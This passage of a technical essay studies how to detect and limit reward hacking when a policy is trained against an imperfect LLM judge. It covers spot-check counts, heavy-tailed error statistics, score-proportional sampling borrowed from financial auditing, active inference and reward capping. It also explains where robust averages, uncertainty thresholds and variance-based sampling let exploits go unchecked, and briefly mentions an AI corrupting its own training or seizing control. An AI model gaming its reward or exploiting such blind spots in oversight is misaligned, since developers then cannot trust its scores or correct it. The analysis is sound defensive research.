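|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of catching at least one exploit | 3t | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Limiting inflation to 0.1 points after a clean sample, if no error exceeds t | 30t | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| An average correction with a standard deviation of 0.1 points | 100t | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

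The last row follows from the standard deviation of the average correction, which is about √(t/n). At $29.50 per check, the entries in the table cost from $8,850 to $29.5 million.

A 95% limit is a cautious upper bound rather than an estimate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can lead to worse decisions later. For example, if one judge has passed 1,000 clean checks and another has passed 100, their limits are 0.3% and 3%, so the second judge looks ten times worse only because the expert has checked it less. The paper recommends a Bayesian estimate that starts from what the developer already knows, such as the error rates of similar judges. Several standard priors are meant to represent having no such knowledge, but they give different estimates. After 1,000 clean checks, a uniform prior gives an expected exploit frequency of about 1 in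 1,000, while the Jeffreys prior gives about 1 in 2,000. If every exploit is overrated by 10,000 points, these frequencies imply inflation of 10 and 5 points.

### Why there is no limit without a cap

If nobody knows the largest possible error, no number of checks yields a useful upper limit on the average error. This follows from a theorem in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956). The theorem applies to any family of distributions in which every distribution has a finite mean, every number is the mean of some distribution, and mixing two distributions gives another in the family. For such a family, if a test of a claim about the mean rejects the claim at most 5% of the time when it is true, the test also rejects it at most 5% of the time when it is false. The developer would do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting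 the claim at random 5% of the time. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) connects the theorem to upper limits on the mean of quantities that cannot be negative, such as the errors of a judge that only overrates.

The proof hides a large error where the sample is unlikely to find it. Let P be the distribution of a harmless judge's errors, and suppose some method usually reports, from n checks, that the average error is below b. Now replace a share 1/j of P with a distribution H:

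G = (1 − 1/j) · P + (1/j) · H.

For any j, H can have a mean large enough to push the average error under G above b. The probability that none of the n checks on G come from H is (1 − 1/j)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as j increases. So when j is large, the data almost always come from P alone, and the method gives the same limit as it would under P, which is false for G.

For example, suppose a judge is exactly right except on one output in a million, which it overrates by 100 million points. Its average error is 100. With 1,000 checks, the expert has a 99.9% chance of seeing no error. Any method that concludes from an error-free sample that the average error is below 100 will therefore be wrong about this judge 99.9% of the time. A million checks would probably catch this error, but the same problem arises with a rarer, larger one.

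The theorem still applies if the developer knows only that the errors have a finite variance, because the mixture can have one too. A known upper bound on the variance does help. The usual confidence interval, the sample average plus or minus two standard errors, also fails because it estimates the variance from the same checks. At t = 10,000, about 90% of samples of 1,000 checks contain no exploit. In those samples, the interval is narrow and close to zero, although the true average is 1.

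If errors cannot be negative, the difficulty applies only to upper limits on the average error. A developer can count every error above 100 as 100 and estimate the average of these capped errors, which is never more than the true average. Checks can therefore prove a minimum for how much a judge inflates scores on average, but not a maximum.

*Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) assumes a known, bounded range so that its confidence intervals hold for every distribution on that range and every sample size. If the judge and expert both score from 0 to 100, the scale sets the range. A developer whose judge has no fixed scale can impose a cap, which a later section covers.

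### When the tail has some known limit

A developer might have no cap but know a limit M on the average of |X|^(1+ε), for some ε between 0 and 1. With ε = 1, this is a limit on the average squared error. A smaller ε allows a heavier tail. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give the best possible guarantee in this case. For some distributions that meet the condition, any estimate from n observations misses the mean, with probability at least δ, by more than

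(M^(1/ε) · ln(2/δ) / n)^(ε/(1+ε)),

and a suitable method guarantees an error of the same order. The guaranteed error therefore shrinks as n to the power −ε/(1+ε).

| ε | Guaranteed error shrinks as | Checks needed to halve it | Checks needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many | 100 times as many |
| 0.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| 0.25 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times as many | 100,000 times as many |
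| 0.1 | n^(−1/11) | 2,048 times as many | 100 billion times as many |

The proof of the lower bound again uses a rare judge error that the sample can miss. Two judges could both be exactly right except on a few outputs, which one overrates by c points and the other underrates by c points. If the sample contains none of those outputs, both judges produce identical data, so any estimate is wrong about at least one of them. In *Bandits with heavy tail*, Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012) build their hardest cases from a value of size t that occurs with probability t^(−(1+ε)).

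The running example has the same form. The base policy's exploit has probability 1/t², so ε = 1, while the trained policy's exploit has probability 1/t, so ε = 0. When ε = 0, the exponent in the guarantee is zero, and no number of checks gives an accuracy that holds for every t. Training thus moves the example from the first row of the table to below the last one, which makes a tail measured on the base policy a poor basis for choosing n.

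*Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance* (Tajdini, Scarlett and colleagues, 2026) shows that an estimator can reach the best rate without being given ε or M. The guaranteed error still depends on M, so a developer who doesn't know M gets a good estimate but cannot tell how good it is. The result also covers models with several coefficients, such as one that predicts true value from the judge score, answer length and topic. The number of checks needed grows in proportion to d + ln(1/δ), where d is the number of coefficients. At 95% confidence, a model with 50 coefficients needs about 13 times as many checks as a model with one.

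The number of checks grows much more slowly when a developer wants to estimate the average error in many categories of prompt at once. Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, prove a bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of averages. At 95% confidence, going from one category to 1,000 multiplies the bound by about 3.3. A developer can't use either result to set the number of checks, because the first proof assumes more than a trillion observations and the second assumes at least 7,000 groups of observations.

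### Why robust averages hide exploits

The methods that achieve these guarantees reduce the influence of extreme values. Median-of-means splits the sample into groups, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages. For 95% confidence, Lugosi and Mendelson's theorem uses 30 groups, so 1,000 checks give about 33 per group. At t = 100, the sample contains about ten exploits, so most groups contain none. The median is therefore close to zero in about 99% of samples, although the true inflation is 1. The plain average of the same 1,000 errors would usually be fairly close to 1.

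This is consistent with the guarantee. The errors have a standard deviation of about 10, and for that spread the theorem guarantees only that the estimate will be within about 3.1 of the truth. Median-of-means was designed for very high confidence. At 95% confidence, its error bound is about twice that of the plain average, and it becomes smaller only above about 99.4%.

Truncation has the same weakness. Bubeck and colleagues analyse an average that replaces every value beyond a threshold with zero. If the average of |X|^(1+ε) is at most u, a threshold of B removes at most u/B^ε from the mean. For the base policy in the running example, ε and u are both 1. With 1,000 checks and 95% confidence, their formula gives a final threshold of about 18, so truncation removes at most 0.055 points. If the developer keeps this threshold after training, truncation replaces the error on every exploit overrated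 by more than 18 points with zero, which removes the entire 1 point of inflation from the estimate.

When the corrected score is used as a reward, truncation also changes what the policy learns. Suppose the check rate is 1% and the training code limits any single correction to 10,000 points. An exploit overrated by 100 points needs a correction of 10,000, so its average reward still equals its true value. An exploit overrated by 10,000 points needs a correction of 1,000,000, but the code subtracts only 10,000 in one case out of 100. This removes 100 points on average and leaves 9,900 undeserved points. If the code discards oversized corrections instead, the exploit keeps all 10,000. Either way, the largest exploits gain the most, because the code limits the penalty for a caught exploit but not the reward for an uncaught one. Limiting the judge score before calculating the correction avoids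 this imbalance.

### How many expert checks the judge can save

A developer can always buy more judge scores, but beyond a certain point they don't make the estimate of average true value more precise. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved this for pass-or-fail scores. With a given number of expert labels, even an unlimited supply of judge scores helps an unbiased estimate at most as much as multiplying the labels by

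1 / (1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the expert's. If the judge agrees with the expert at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly, r² is at most one half. The judge is then worth at most a doubling of the expert labels, which is the limit that Frankel and colleagues cite.

A high rate of agreement with the expert does not guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of expert checks needed. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are correct, and a judge accepts a random 90% without reading them. The judge agrees with the expert 82% of the time and has the right average score, but its scores have zero correlation with the expert's, so using it saves no checks.

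Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible saving factor on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers. With pass-or-fail scores, the factor stayed below two except when the strongest judges scored Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU it was often far below two. Letting the judge give probabilities raised the factor a little, to slightly above two for one stronger model.

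The limit is looser when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can at most quadruple the effective number of expert labels. The proof also assumes that the expert sees a uniform random sample, so it does not cover size-proportional checking, in which the expert is more likely to see high-scoring outputs.

Rare exploits can remove nearly all the saving. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1, and the judge is exactly right except on the exploits it overrates by 100. These errors have a variance of about 100, so r² is about 0.01, and the best use of the judge saves about 1% of the expert checks. The corrected reward gives the judge's scores full weight, which is worse than ignoring them. The corrected reward's batch average has about 100 times the variance of a plain average of the expert's verdicts.

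The developer should therefore measure average true value by averaging the expert's verdicts. With 1,000 checks, the 95% interval is about ±0.06 points. Subtracting this average from the batch's average judge score, which is known exactly, measures the inflation with the same precision. This works even at t = 10,000, where the average correction has a standard deviation of 3.2. It does not contradict Bahadur and Savage, because it requires a known limit on the spread of the true value V instead of one on the error X.

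This method can reveal that a run has gone wrong, but it cannot replace the corrected reward in training because it gives one number for the whole batch and does not identify the exploits. A reward based only on the expert's verdicts would provide no training signal for the other 99% of the policy's outputs.

### When rare harm is tolerable

If some outputs do enormous harm, the true value V has a heavy tail of its own, and averaging the expert's verdicts no longer works. By the rule of three, if n checks find no harmful output, the average loss per output is below about 3h/n with 95% confidence, where h is the most that one output can lose compared with an ordinary one. With 1,000 checks, this limit is 0.03 points for h = 10 and 30 points for h = 10,000. Capping the judge's score does not reduce h, because a harmful answer can have an ordinary score.

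Choosing h requires a view of how bad the worst output could be. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two reference points for AI agents. Baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, which is typically far lower because it lacks everything people have built or maintained. A robot that breaks a vase produces an outcome slightly below baseline value, and outcomes become more catastrophic as they approach orthogonal value. They prefer orthogonal value to the usual worst case, which describes a capable agent trying to do harm.

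A developer who sets h to the difference between these two values assumes that the policy is indifferent to harm. That assumption could be too optimistic for a policy trained against a flawed judge, because the outputs with the largest errors may also be the worst, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example.

If a single output could cause such a catastrophe, random checks cannot feasibly show that it is unlikely enough. To keep the chance of a catastrophe in a million outputs below 1%, its frequency must be below 1 in 100 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million clean checks and cost nearly $9 billion.

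*Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) describes when rare failures are acceptable. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over a long period counts. That period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In particular, the system must not be able to corrupt its own training or seize control before retraining changes its behaviour.

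In the formal version, ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes effect. The goal is to keep the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, from growing faster than ρk√T. The average loss per decision then shrinks at least as fast as ρk/√T. If ρ is 10 and k is 100, this bound on the average is 1 point after a million decisions and 0.1 after 100 million, ignoring a constant factor. The guarantee is useful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

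Christiano argues that ordinary online training can reach this goal if its training signal is an unbiased estimate of each decision's value. The corrected reward meets that condition. However, the standard proof requires convex losses, which neural networks do not have, and Christiano only expects a similar result to hold for neural networks. When checks are rare, the developer may also wait a long time for the first useful correction.

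During that wait, a policy checked at rate p produces about 1/p harmful outputs, on average, before the expert catches one. This number doesn't depend on how rare harmful outputs are, because rarer ones take longer to accumulate. With 95% confidence, the number is below about 3/p, so the loss before the first catch is below about 3h/p. At a check rate of 1%, that means up to about 300 harmful outputs. If each is a legal memo that costs $500 to fix, the loss is at most about $150,000, which a large firm might accept, but if each is a dosing error that kills a patient, the same check rate is indefensible. And if the first harmful output would do irreversible harm, a 1% random check has only a 1% chance of stopping it, even if checks happen before anyone acts on the output.

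A process can be unsafe even when each decision in it has low stakes. Christiano imagines a world in which every large change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. An AI system could still do great damage there if people didn't understand what each step was for. An expert who checked the steps one at a time could approve them all, in which case checking more of them would not prevent the damage.

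## Choosing which outputs the expert sees

The counts in the previous section assume that every output has the same chance of reaching the expert. But the corrected reward only requires that each output's chance be known and above zero, so the developer can check some outputs far more often than others. The judge score is a natural basis for choosing them, because the judge already scores every output and a hugely overrated output normally has a huge score.

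### Checking in proportion to the score

Suppose the true value V is never negative. Then the error X = U − V cannot exceed the judge score U. Let the expert check each output y with probability

p(y) = k · U(y),

where k is a constant that sets the budget. If kU is above 1, the expert always checks the output, and its reward is exactly V. For any other overrated output, the correction is

X/p(y) = X/(kU) ≤ 1/k.

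The same inequality limits the noise. The variance of an output's reward is X²(1 − p)/p, which is at most X · X/(kU), and therefore at most X/k. Averaged over all outputs, the variance is at most

(average of X)/k.

Uniform checking gives a variance proportional to the average of X², which is infinite for the Pareto tail 1/t². Size-proportional checking keeps the variance finite whenever the mean is finite. The Pareto tail has a mean of 2, so with k = 0.005 the variance stays below 400. The expected number of checks per output is at most k times the average judge score.

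The policy gains nothing on average by producing outputs with low check rates, because the mean reward is V at every rate. But the derivation assumes that the judge only overrates outputs. If the judge underrates an output, the error can be much larger than the score, and the expert never sees an output that scores 0.

A uniform check rate of 1% uses 1,000 checks on the previous section's batch of 100,000 outputs. If honest outputs score about 1, an exploit overrated by t scores t, and k = 0.005, the expert checks 0.5% of honest outputs, half of the exploits at t = 100, and every exploit at t = 200 or above.

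| Overrating t | Exploits in the batch | Exploits checked, uniform | Exploits checked, by score | Total checks, by score | Standard deviation of the average correction, uniform | The same, by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 995 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 600 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 510 | 3.2 | 0 |

The last two columns leave out ordinary errors on honest outputs. At t = 10,000, uniform checking misses every exploit in 90% of batches, while size-proportional checking finds them all with about half as many checks. At t = 100, size-proportional checking gives an exploit a reward of 100 if the expert doesn't check it and −100 if the expert does. Under uniform checking, a checked exploit got −9,900.

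This means the expert checks honest outputs less often. If the judge's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.5, the lower check rate raises the noise in an honest output's reward from about 5 to about 7.

Size-proportional checking also helps before an exploit has spread. At the base policy's rate, the batch contains about 10 exploits overrated by 100. Size-proportional checking gives the expert a 99.9% chance of catching at least one, compared with 10% under uniform checking. Over a run of 5.3 million outputs with a budget of about 5,300 checks, k would have to be 0.001, and the expert would catch about 53 of the 530 exploits, compared with 0.5 under uniform checking.

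If exploits spread, the average score and the number of checks both rise. If 10% of outputs were exploits overrated by 100, k = 0.005 would require about 5,450 checks per batch. A developer limited to 1,000 checks would have to lower k to about 0.0009, and the expert would still see about 900 of the 10,000 exploits. The developer can calculate k from the scores before drawing any checks, so this adjustment does not bias the reward.

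### The precedent in financial auditing

Auditors have used this rule for decades to estimate how much a company's books overstate what it is owed on its invoices. If an invoice cannot be worth less than zero, its overstatement cannot exceed its book value. In monetary unit sampling, the auditor picks dollars at random and examines the invoice each one belongs to, so an invoice for $10,000 is 100 times as likely to be examined as one for $100. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) applies the idea to vote counts. It notes that errors in both fields are usually zero or small but can be large, which makes estimates based on a standard distribution very inaccurate.

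For each invoice, the auditor records the tainting, which Pap and van Zuijlen (2000) define as the difference between book value and audited value, divided by the book value. For a judge, the tainting is X/U, and a value of 1 means the whole score is error.

Taintings of overstated items lie between 0 and 1, so the auditor can set an upper limit on the total error without knowing the largest possible error. If 1,000 sampled dollars contain no error, the rule of three limits the overstatement to 0.3% of total book value with 95% confidence. The same result for a judge whose scores average 1 would limit the inflation to 0.003 points. With 1,000 clean uniform checks and possible errors of up to 10,000, the limit was 30 points.

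When the sample does contain errors, auditors often use the Stringer bound, which adds an allowance for each tainting. With the taintings sorted from largest to smallest, the 95% bound on the overstated share is approximately

(3.0 + 1.7z₁ + 1.6z₂ + 1.5z₃ + …)/n.

For example, if a sample of 1,000 dollars includes one from a worthless invoice and one from an invoice overstated by half, the Stringer bound is about 5.5/1,000, or 0.55% of book value. The bound tends to be cautious, so the true overstatement usually stays below it more often than the stated 95% of the time. Pap and van Zuijlen studied several proposed replacements for large samples and concluded that none worked as well.

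This does not contradict Bahadur and Savage's theorem. Just as an auditor limits the error in the books that exist, a developer who samples by score limits the error in the outputs that the judge has already scored. If a judge overrates one output in a million by 100 million points, a batch of 100,000 outputs will probably not contain such an output. The developer then can't detect the error from the sample, but it doesn't affect the batch's rewards either. If such an output does appear, its high score ensures that the expert checks it before the training code uses the reward.

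In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) worked out how an auditor should choose transactions one at a time until the estimate of the total misstatement is accurate enough. To be completely certain, an auditor must check transactions from largest to smallest until the remaining ones are too small to matter. Random sampling lets the auditor stop much earlier, with a small chance of error. The ideal rule picks each transaction with probability proportional to the amount misstated, because every sampled transaction then gives the same estimate of the total. The auditor doesn't know that amount, so Shekhar and colleagues use book value instead, which minimizes the largest possible weighted error.

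One set of simulations used accounts in which the large transactions were on average 10 to 1,000 times the size of the small ones. Sampling by value gave narrower intervals than uniform sampling in all four settings, including those where the large transactions had the smallest misstated fractions. The advantage was greatest when only a few transactions were large. The basic uniform method required examining every transaction to get an interval 5 percentage points wide at 95% confidence.

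An auditor may also have software that predicts how much of each transaction is misstated. When these predictions were within 10% of the truth, sampling by value times predicted misstatement did better still. When that accuracy isn't guaranteed, Shekhar and colleagues recommend sampling by value and using the predictions only to reduce noise in the estimate, giving them less weight if they prove poor. A developer could use a second judge's scores in the same way.

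### Where the score is a poor guide

The gain from sampling by score depends on how widely scores vary. The rubric judges in Mahmoud's experiments make many errors of about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under sampling by score, the expert would check an answer that scores 0.8 only twice as often as one that scores 0.4, and the judges make these errors on both. Uniform checks measure such errors well, so sampling by score would add little.

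On a bounded scale, scores can also cluster at the top, as they did in Liu's experiments. If every output gets the maximum score, size-proportional checking checks every output at the same rate, just as uniform checking does.

High scores can also be correct. If 1 output in 100 is really worth 100 points and the judge scores it correctly, about half of the checks go to confirming correct high scores. The reward is still correct on average, but the other outputs get half as many checks as under a uniform rule.

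The check rates also depend on where the scale's zero is. Adding 10 points to every score doesn't affect GRPO, but it makes the check rates of good and bad outputs more similar. The zero should be the lowest true value an output can have.

That is a problem if outputs can do harm. If the worst output has a true value of −100, an answer with an ordinary score of 1 could be overrated by 101 points. At k = 0.005, the correction would then be 20,200, about twice what it would be under uniform checking. The developer can restore the guarantee by checking in proportion to U + 100, since X can never exceed that. But with a budget of 1,000 checks, the rates would be about 1% for an honest output and 2% for an exploit that scores 100. The more harm an ordinary-looking output can do, the closer the rule comes to uniform checking. No rule based on the score can distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless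 one with the same score.

### Checking where past verdicts varied

A developer can use earlier checks to predict where the errors are, instead of assuming the worst about every high score. If an output has error X and check rate p, raising p slightly reduces the output's noise by about X²/p² per extra check. In the best allocation this gain is equal for all outputs, since otherwise moving checks from one output to another would help. The ideal check rate is therefore proportional to the size of the error.

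Zrnic and Candès (2024) build a method on this result in *Active Statistical Inference*. They train a second model on earlier labels to predict the size of the first model's errors, then set check rates in proportion to its predictions. For yes-or-no labels, they use the first model's uncertainty estimate instead. In their experiments on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, the method needed up to about 80% fewer labels than a classical random sample.

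The danger is an output with a large error but a predicted error near zero. If an exploit is overrated by 100, but the model predicts that it is almost certainly fine and gives it a check rate of 1 in 10,000, a single expert check of it produces a correction of a million points. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the predicted rates with a uniform rate. In the version that learns as it goes, each gets half the budget by default. Every output then has at least half the uniform rate, so its noise variance is at most about twice what uniform checking would give, however bad the predictions are.

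Later papers treat this weakness as the main problem. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) notes that the original method beats uniform sampling when the uncertainty scores reflect the model's real errors, but that uncertainty is hard to measure. It therefore sets check rates between those based on the scores and uniform ones. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, also find the original method brittle when uncertainty estimates are noisy. They learn a smooth rule for turning uncertainty into check rates, chosen to minimize the estimate's variance.

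*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) bases the check rates on how much the human label itself varies. Its method, AAELI, predicts each label from the scores of several cheap judges and estimates the standard deviation around that prediction. For pass-or-fail labels, the standard deviation is 0.5 for outputs with a 50% chance of passing and 0.1 for outputs with a 99% chance, so AAELI checks the first group five times as often, within its limits on the rates. It checks every output at the same rate until it has 30 labels, and it refits its models every 50 outputs. When the average check rate is 20%, no output's rate falls below 5%.

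AAELI was used to measure how often a DeepSeek model agreed with human preferences on 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers. The true rate was about 62%. AAELI needed about 870 human labels to get a 95% interval 10 percentage points wide, while the next best method, from *Robust Sampling*, needed about 1,100. These intervals remain valid however often the evaluator looks at them. The reductions were similar for the average political leaning of news articles (483 labels against 566) and the share of headlines containing misinformation (616 against 742).

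Only part of this saving comes from choosing which items to check. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, switching from uniform check rates to AAELI's, with everything else the same, reduced the number of labels needed by 10.4%. With uniform rates for both methods, AAELI needed 36.4% fewer labels than standard prediction-powered inference, partly because it combines labels and judge scores differently and partly because it constructs intervals differently. They also compared AAELI with two simpler ways of combining labels and scores, using the same interval method for all three. The three performed similarly when the predictions were well calibrated, but AAELI needed fewer labels when the predictions were not.

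The same simulations tested two shortcuts. Checking outputs where the judges were undecided on average did about as well as uniform checking, but checking outputs where the judges disagreed did markedly worse. The outputs that judges disagree on are not necessarily the ones where people's verdicts are hard to predict.

AAELI also remained valid and needed the fewest labels when all the simulated judges failed together on about 8% of items. Exploits in a training run can be much rarer. If an exploit occurs once in 10,000 outputs, the first 30 labels will almost certainly not include it. The exploit's scores look like those of excellent answers, for which past verdicts hardly varied, so AAELI would give it the minimum sampling rate.

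That minimum would be 0.25% if scaled down to an average rate of 1%. The expert would then see, on average, only 2.5 of the 1,000 exploits overrated by 100 in the running example's batch until the model learned to recognise them. Uniform checking would find 10, and size-proportional checking would find 500.

After the expert has caught the first few exploits of a type, a model can learn that the type is worthless. Its prediction can then replace the judge score in the corrected reward, and the expert doesn't need to see many more exploits of that type. Score-based checking still starts from the judge score, so each one is still overrated by 100 and still needs checking. Gao and colleagues assume that labels lie between 0 and 1 and that the population of items stays the same, but the second assumption fails while a policy is training.

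### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A related design replaces the random draw with an uncertainty threshold. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, to predict which of two answers people prefer. When the model is too uncertain about a pair, the much slower DeepSeek-R1 judges it instead.

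Xu and colleagues' measure of uncertainty grows with a pair's distance from the 6,766 training pairs. They deliberately left out a second kind of uncertainty, which arises when two answers are so close that people would disagree, because a stronger judge can't settle those cases. For comparison, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | No pairs sent | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent | All pairs sent |
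|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, accuracy | 87.3% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench, accuracy | 68.0% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 88.1% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs only | 44.9% | 65.3% | 59.1% | 78.9% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate after training | 28.1% | 29.8% | 28.5% | not tested |

The first three rows show results for the reward model itself, with 42–44% of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1. The last row shows results for a policy trained with the combined rewards, with about 18% of pairs sent. Before training, the policy's win rate was 24.5%.

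Choosing pairs by uncertainty gave clearly better accuracy than choosing them at random. The evidence that it also trains a better policy is weaker. When Xu and colleagues sent about 6% of pairs, chosen at random, to DeepSeek-R1, the trained policy won only 26.5% of comparisons, less than when they sent none. Better verdicts on a few pairs should not make a policy worse, so either the results vary by a point or two from run to run or the two judges' rewards don't combine well. The same policy tied for the best score on another benchmark, MT-Bench.

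The table also shows that on RM-Bench, accuracy was 6 points lower when only the uncertain 44% of pairs went to DeepSeek-R1 than when all of them did. DeepSeek-R1 judged the uncertain pairs in both cases, so the whole gap comes from pairs the threshold held back because the small model was confident about them. On the hard pairs, where the wrong answer is written in a more appealing style, the gap is almost 14 points.

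For training, this is worse than a low check rate. A pair below the threshold is never checked, so its error is never corrected, and the policy can get the full reward for any exploit that leaves the small model confident. Xu and colleagues don't weight the stronger judge's verdicts by check probability because they don't select pairs at random. Their design improves the judge, and a developer could use its output as U, but random expert checks would still have to correct the remaining errors, including DeepSeek-R1's own.

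Xu and colleagues also suggest sending the most uncertain cases to human annotators. In *AURA*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026) describe a system that estimates the probability that a person would agree with each of the judge's decisions, applies evidence from checked cases to similar unchecked ones, and sends uncertain cases to people. They warn that the procedure may preserve and amplify the judge's bias if a developer starts with "trusted" cases selected by the judge under audit and never revises that selection.

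### A minimum rate everywhere

All of these rules need some purely random checks. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for platforms that rank chatbots and choose which pairs of models people compare. A better judge reduces the random sampling the platform needs, and a perfect judge could reduce it to zero. With an imperfect judge, the platform has to keep sampling at random, or no standard estimator can reach the usual accuracy.

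A developer can combine a minimum rate with size-proportional checking by setting

p(y) = 0.005 + 0.0025 · U(y),

up to a maximum of 1. Honest outputs that score 1 then have a check rate of 0.75%, and outputs that score 0 have one of 0.5%. An exploit overrated by 100 has a rate of 25.5%, and its correction is 392 points instead of 200.

Suppose the batch of 100,000 outputs contains 1,000 exploits that score 100 and 1,000 harmful outputs that score 1, the same as honest ones, and the budget allows about 1,000 expert checks. The variance-based rule is unlikely to select either type, because past verdicts on similar-looking outputs hardly varied. The threshold rule is also unlikely to select them, because the judge's confidence is high for both.

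| Rule | Exploits checked, on average | Harmful outputs checked, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 1% | 10 | 10 |
| In proportion to score, k = 0.005 | 500 | 5 |
| By past variance, minimum 0.25% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Only where the judge is uncertain | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum 0.5% plus score | 255 | 7.5 |

The combined rule catches 255 exploits, about half as many as pure size-proportional checking would. That is enough to estimate the average correction for the exploits with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, compared with 0.03 for the pure rule and 0.32 for uniform checking. In return, the expert sees 1.5 times as many of the harmful outputs that the judge score does not reveal. More than 99% of those outputs still go unchecked, and under any of these rules, finding many more of them requires either more checks or a signal other than the judge score that distinguishes them.

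## Limiting what a single error can earn

Most outputs go unchecked, however well a developer chooses which ones to check. If n checks find no errors, inflation could still be as high as about 3B/n, where B is the largest possible error. A developer can lower B by capping the reward. A penalty stricter than KL divergence can also make it harder for the policy to turn a rare output into a common one.

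### Capping the score

The simplest cap is clipping, which replaces every judge score above B with B. If true values are never negative, no error can exceed B after clipping. With B = 10, the exploit overrated by 10,000 in the running example earns 10 points, and its contribution to the trained policy's average score falls from 1 to 0.001.

A cap limits the extra score from each exploit, but not how often the policy produces it. If ordinary answers differ by a point, a gain capped at 10 points still favors the exploit. But the cap does make the KL penalty effective again. Under that penalty, the policy benefits from producing an exploit frequently only if the extra score exceeds β · ln(1/q), where q is the exploit's base probability. In the running example, q is 1/t² for an exploit overrated by t. With a cap, the extra score stops at B while ln(1/q) keeps rising with t. The hardest exploit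 to discourage is then the one overrated by exactly B, which requires a β of about B/(2 ln B).

| Cap B | Clean checks that limit inflation to 0.1 points | β that keeps exploits rare | Improvement possible at that β | Average true value above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 2.2 | 0.46 | 5% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 11 | 0.09 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 72 | 0.014 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 543 | 0.002 | 0.005% |

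The fourth column assumes an accurate judge and normally distributed true values with a standard deviation of 1. The last column shows the signal lost if true values instead have the Pareto tail 1/t². With normal true values, a cap ten standard deviations above the average loses almost no signal.

These losses are for the base policy, and they grow as the policy improves. All outputs above the cap earn the same reward, so training no longer favours the better ones. If all 16 answers in a GRPO group reach the cap, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. The developer can raise the cap, but the number of checks needed rises in proportion.

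The cap should apply to the judge score before the training code calculates the correction. The corrected reward has mean V whatever prediction it starts from, so min(U, B) can replace U without introducing bias. At a check rate of 1%, the exploit overrated by 10,000 gets 10 points if unchecked and −990 if checked with the cap, instead of 10,000 and −990,000 without it. In a batch of 100,000 outputs, checking one such output lowers the average by 0.01 points instead of 10.

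The raw score is still useful for choosing which outputs to check. With size-proportional checking at k = 0.005, an exploit that scores 100 has a 50% chance of reaching the expert. If the cap applies only to the reward, that chance stays the same, but the correction falls from 200 points to 20.

### Fixed, moving and smooth caps

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of limiting rewards. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO, an algorithm in which a second network, the critic, predicts future reward. Very large rewards are hard for the critic to predict, which makes training unstable.

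Their own method applies a sigmoid to the difference between an answer's score and the score of a reference answer to the same prompt:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score − reference score))).

An answer that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5, one that scores a point higher gets 0.73, and an exploit of any size gets at most 1. The largest exploit therefore gains only about twice as much as a one-point improvement. The curve is steepest at the reference level, where training starts, so the policy still learns quickly at first.

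The table shows results after one pass through the training data. The win rate is against the model that training started from, corrected for answer length. The language model DeepSeek-V3 judged both benchmarks.

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Score on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reinforcement learning | 50% | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% | 1.26 |
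| Rescaled to between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid of the difference from the reference | 70.8% | 5.06 |

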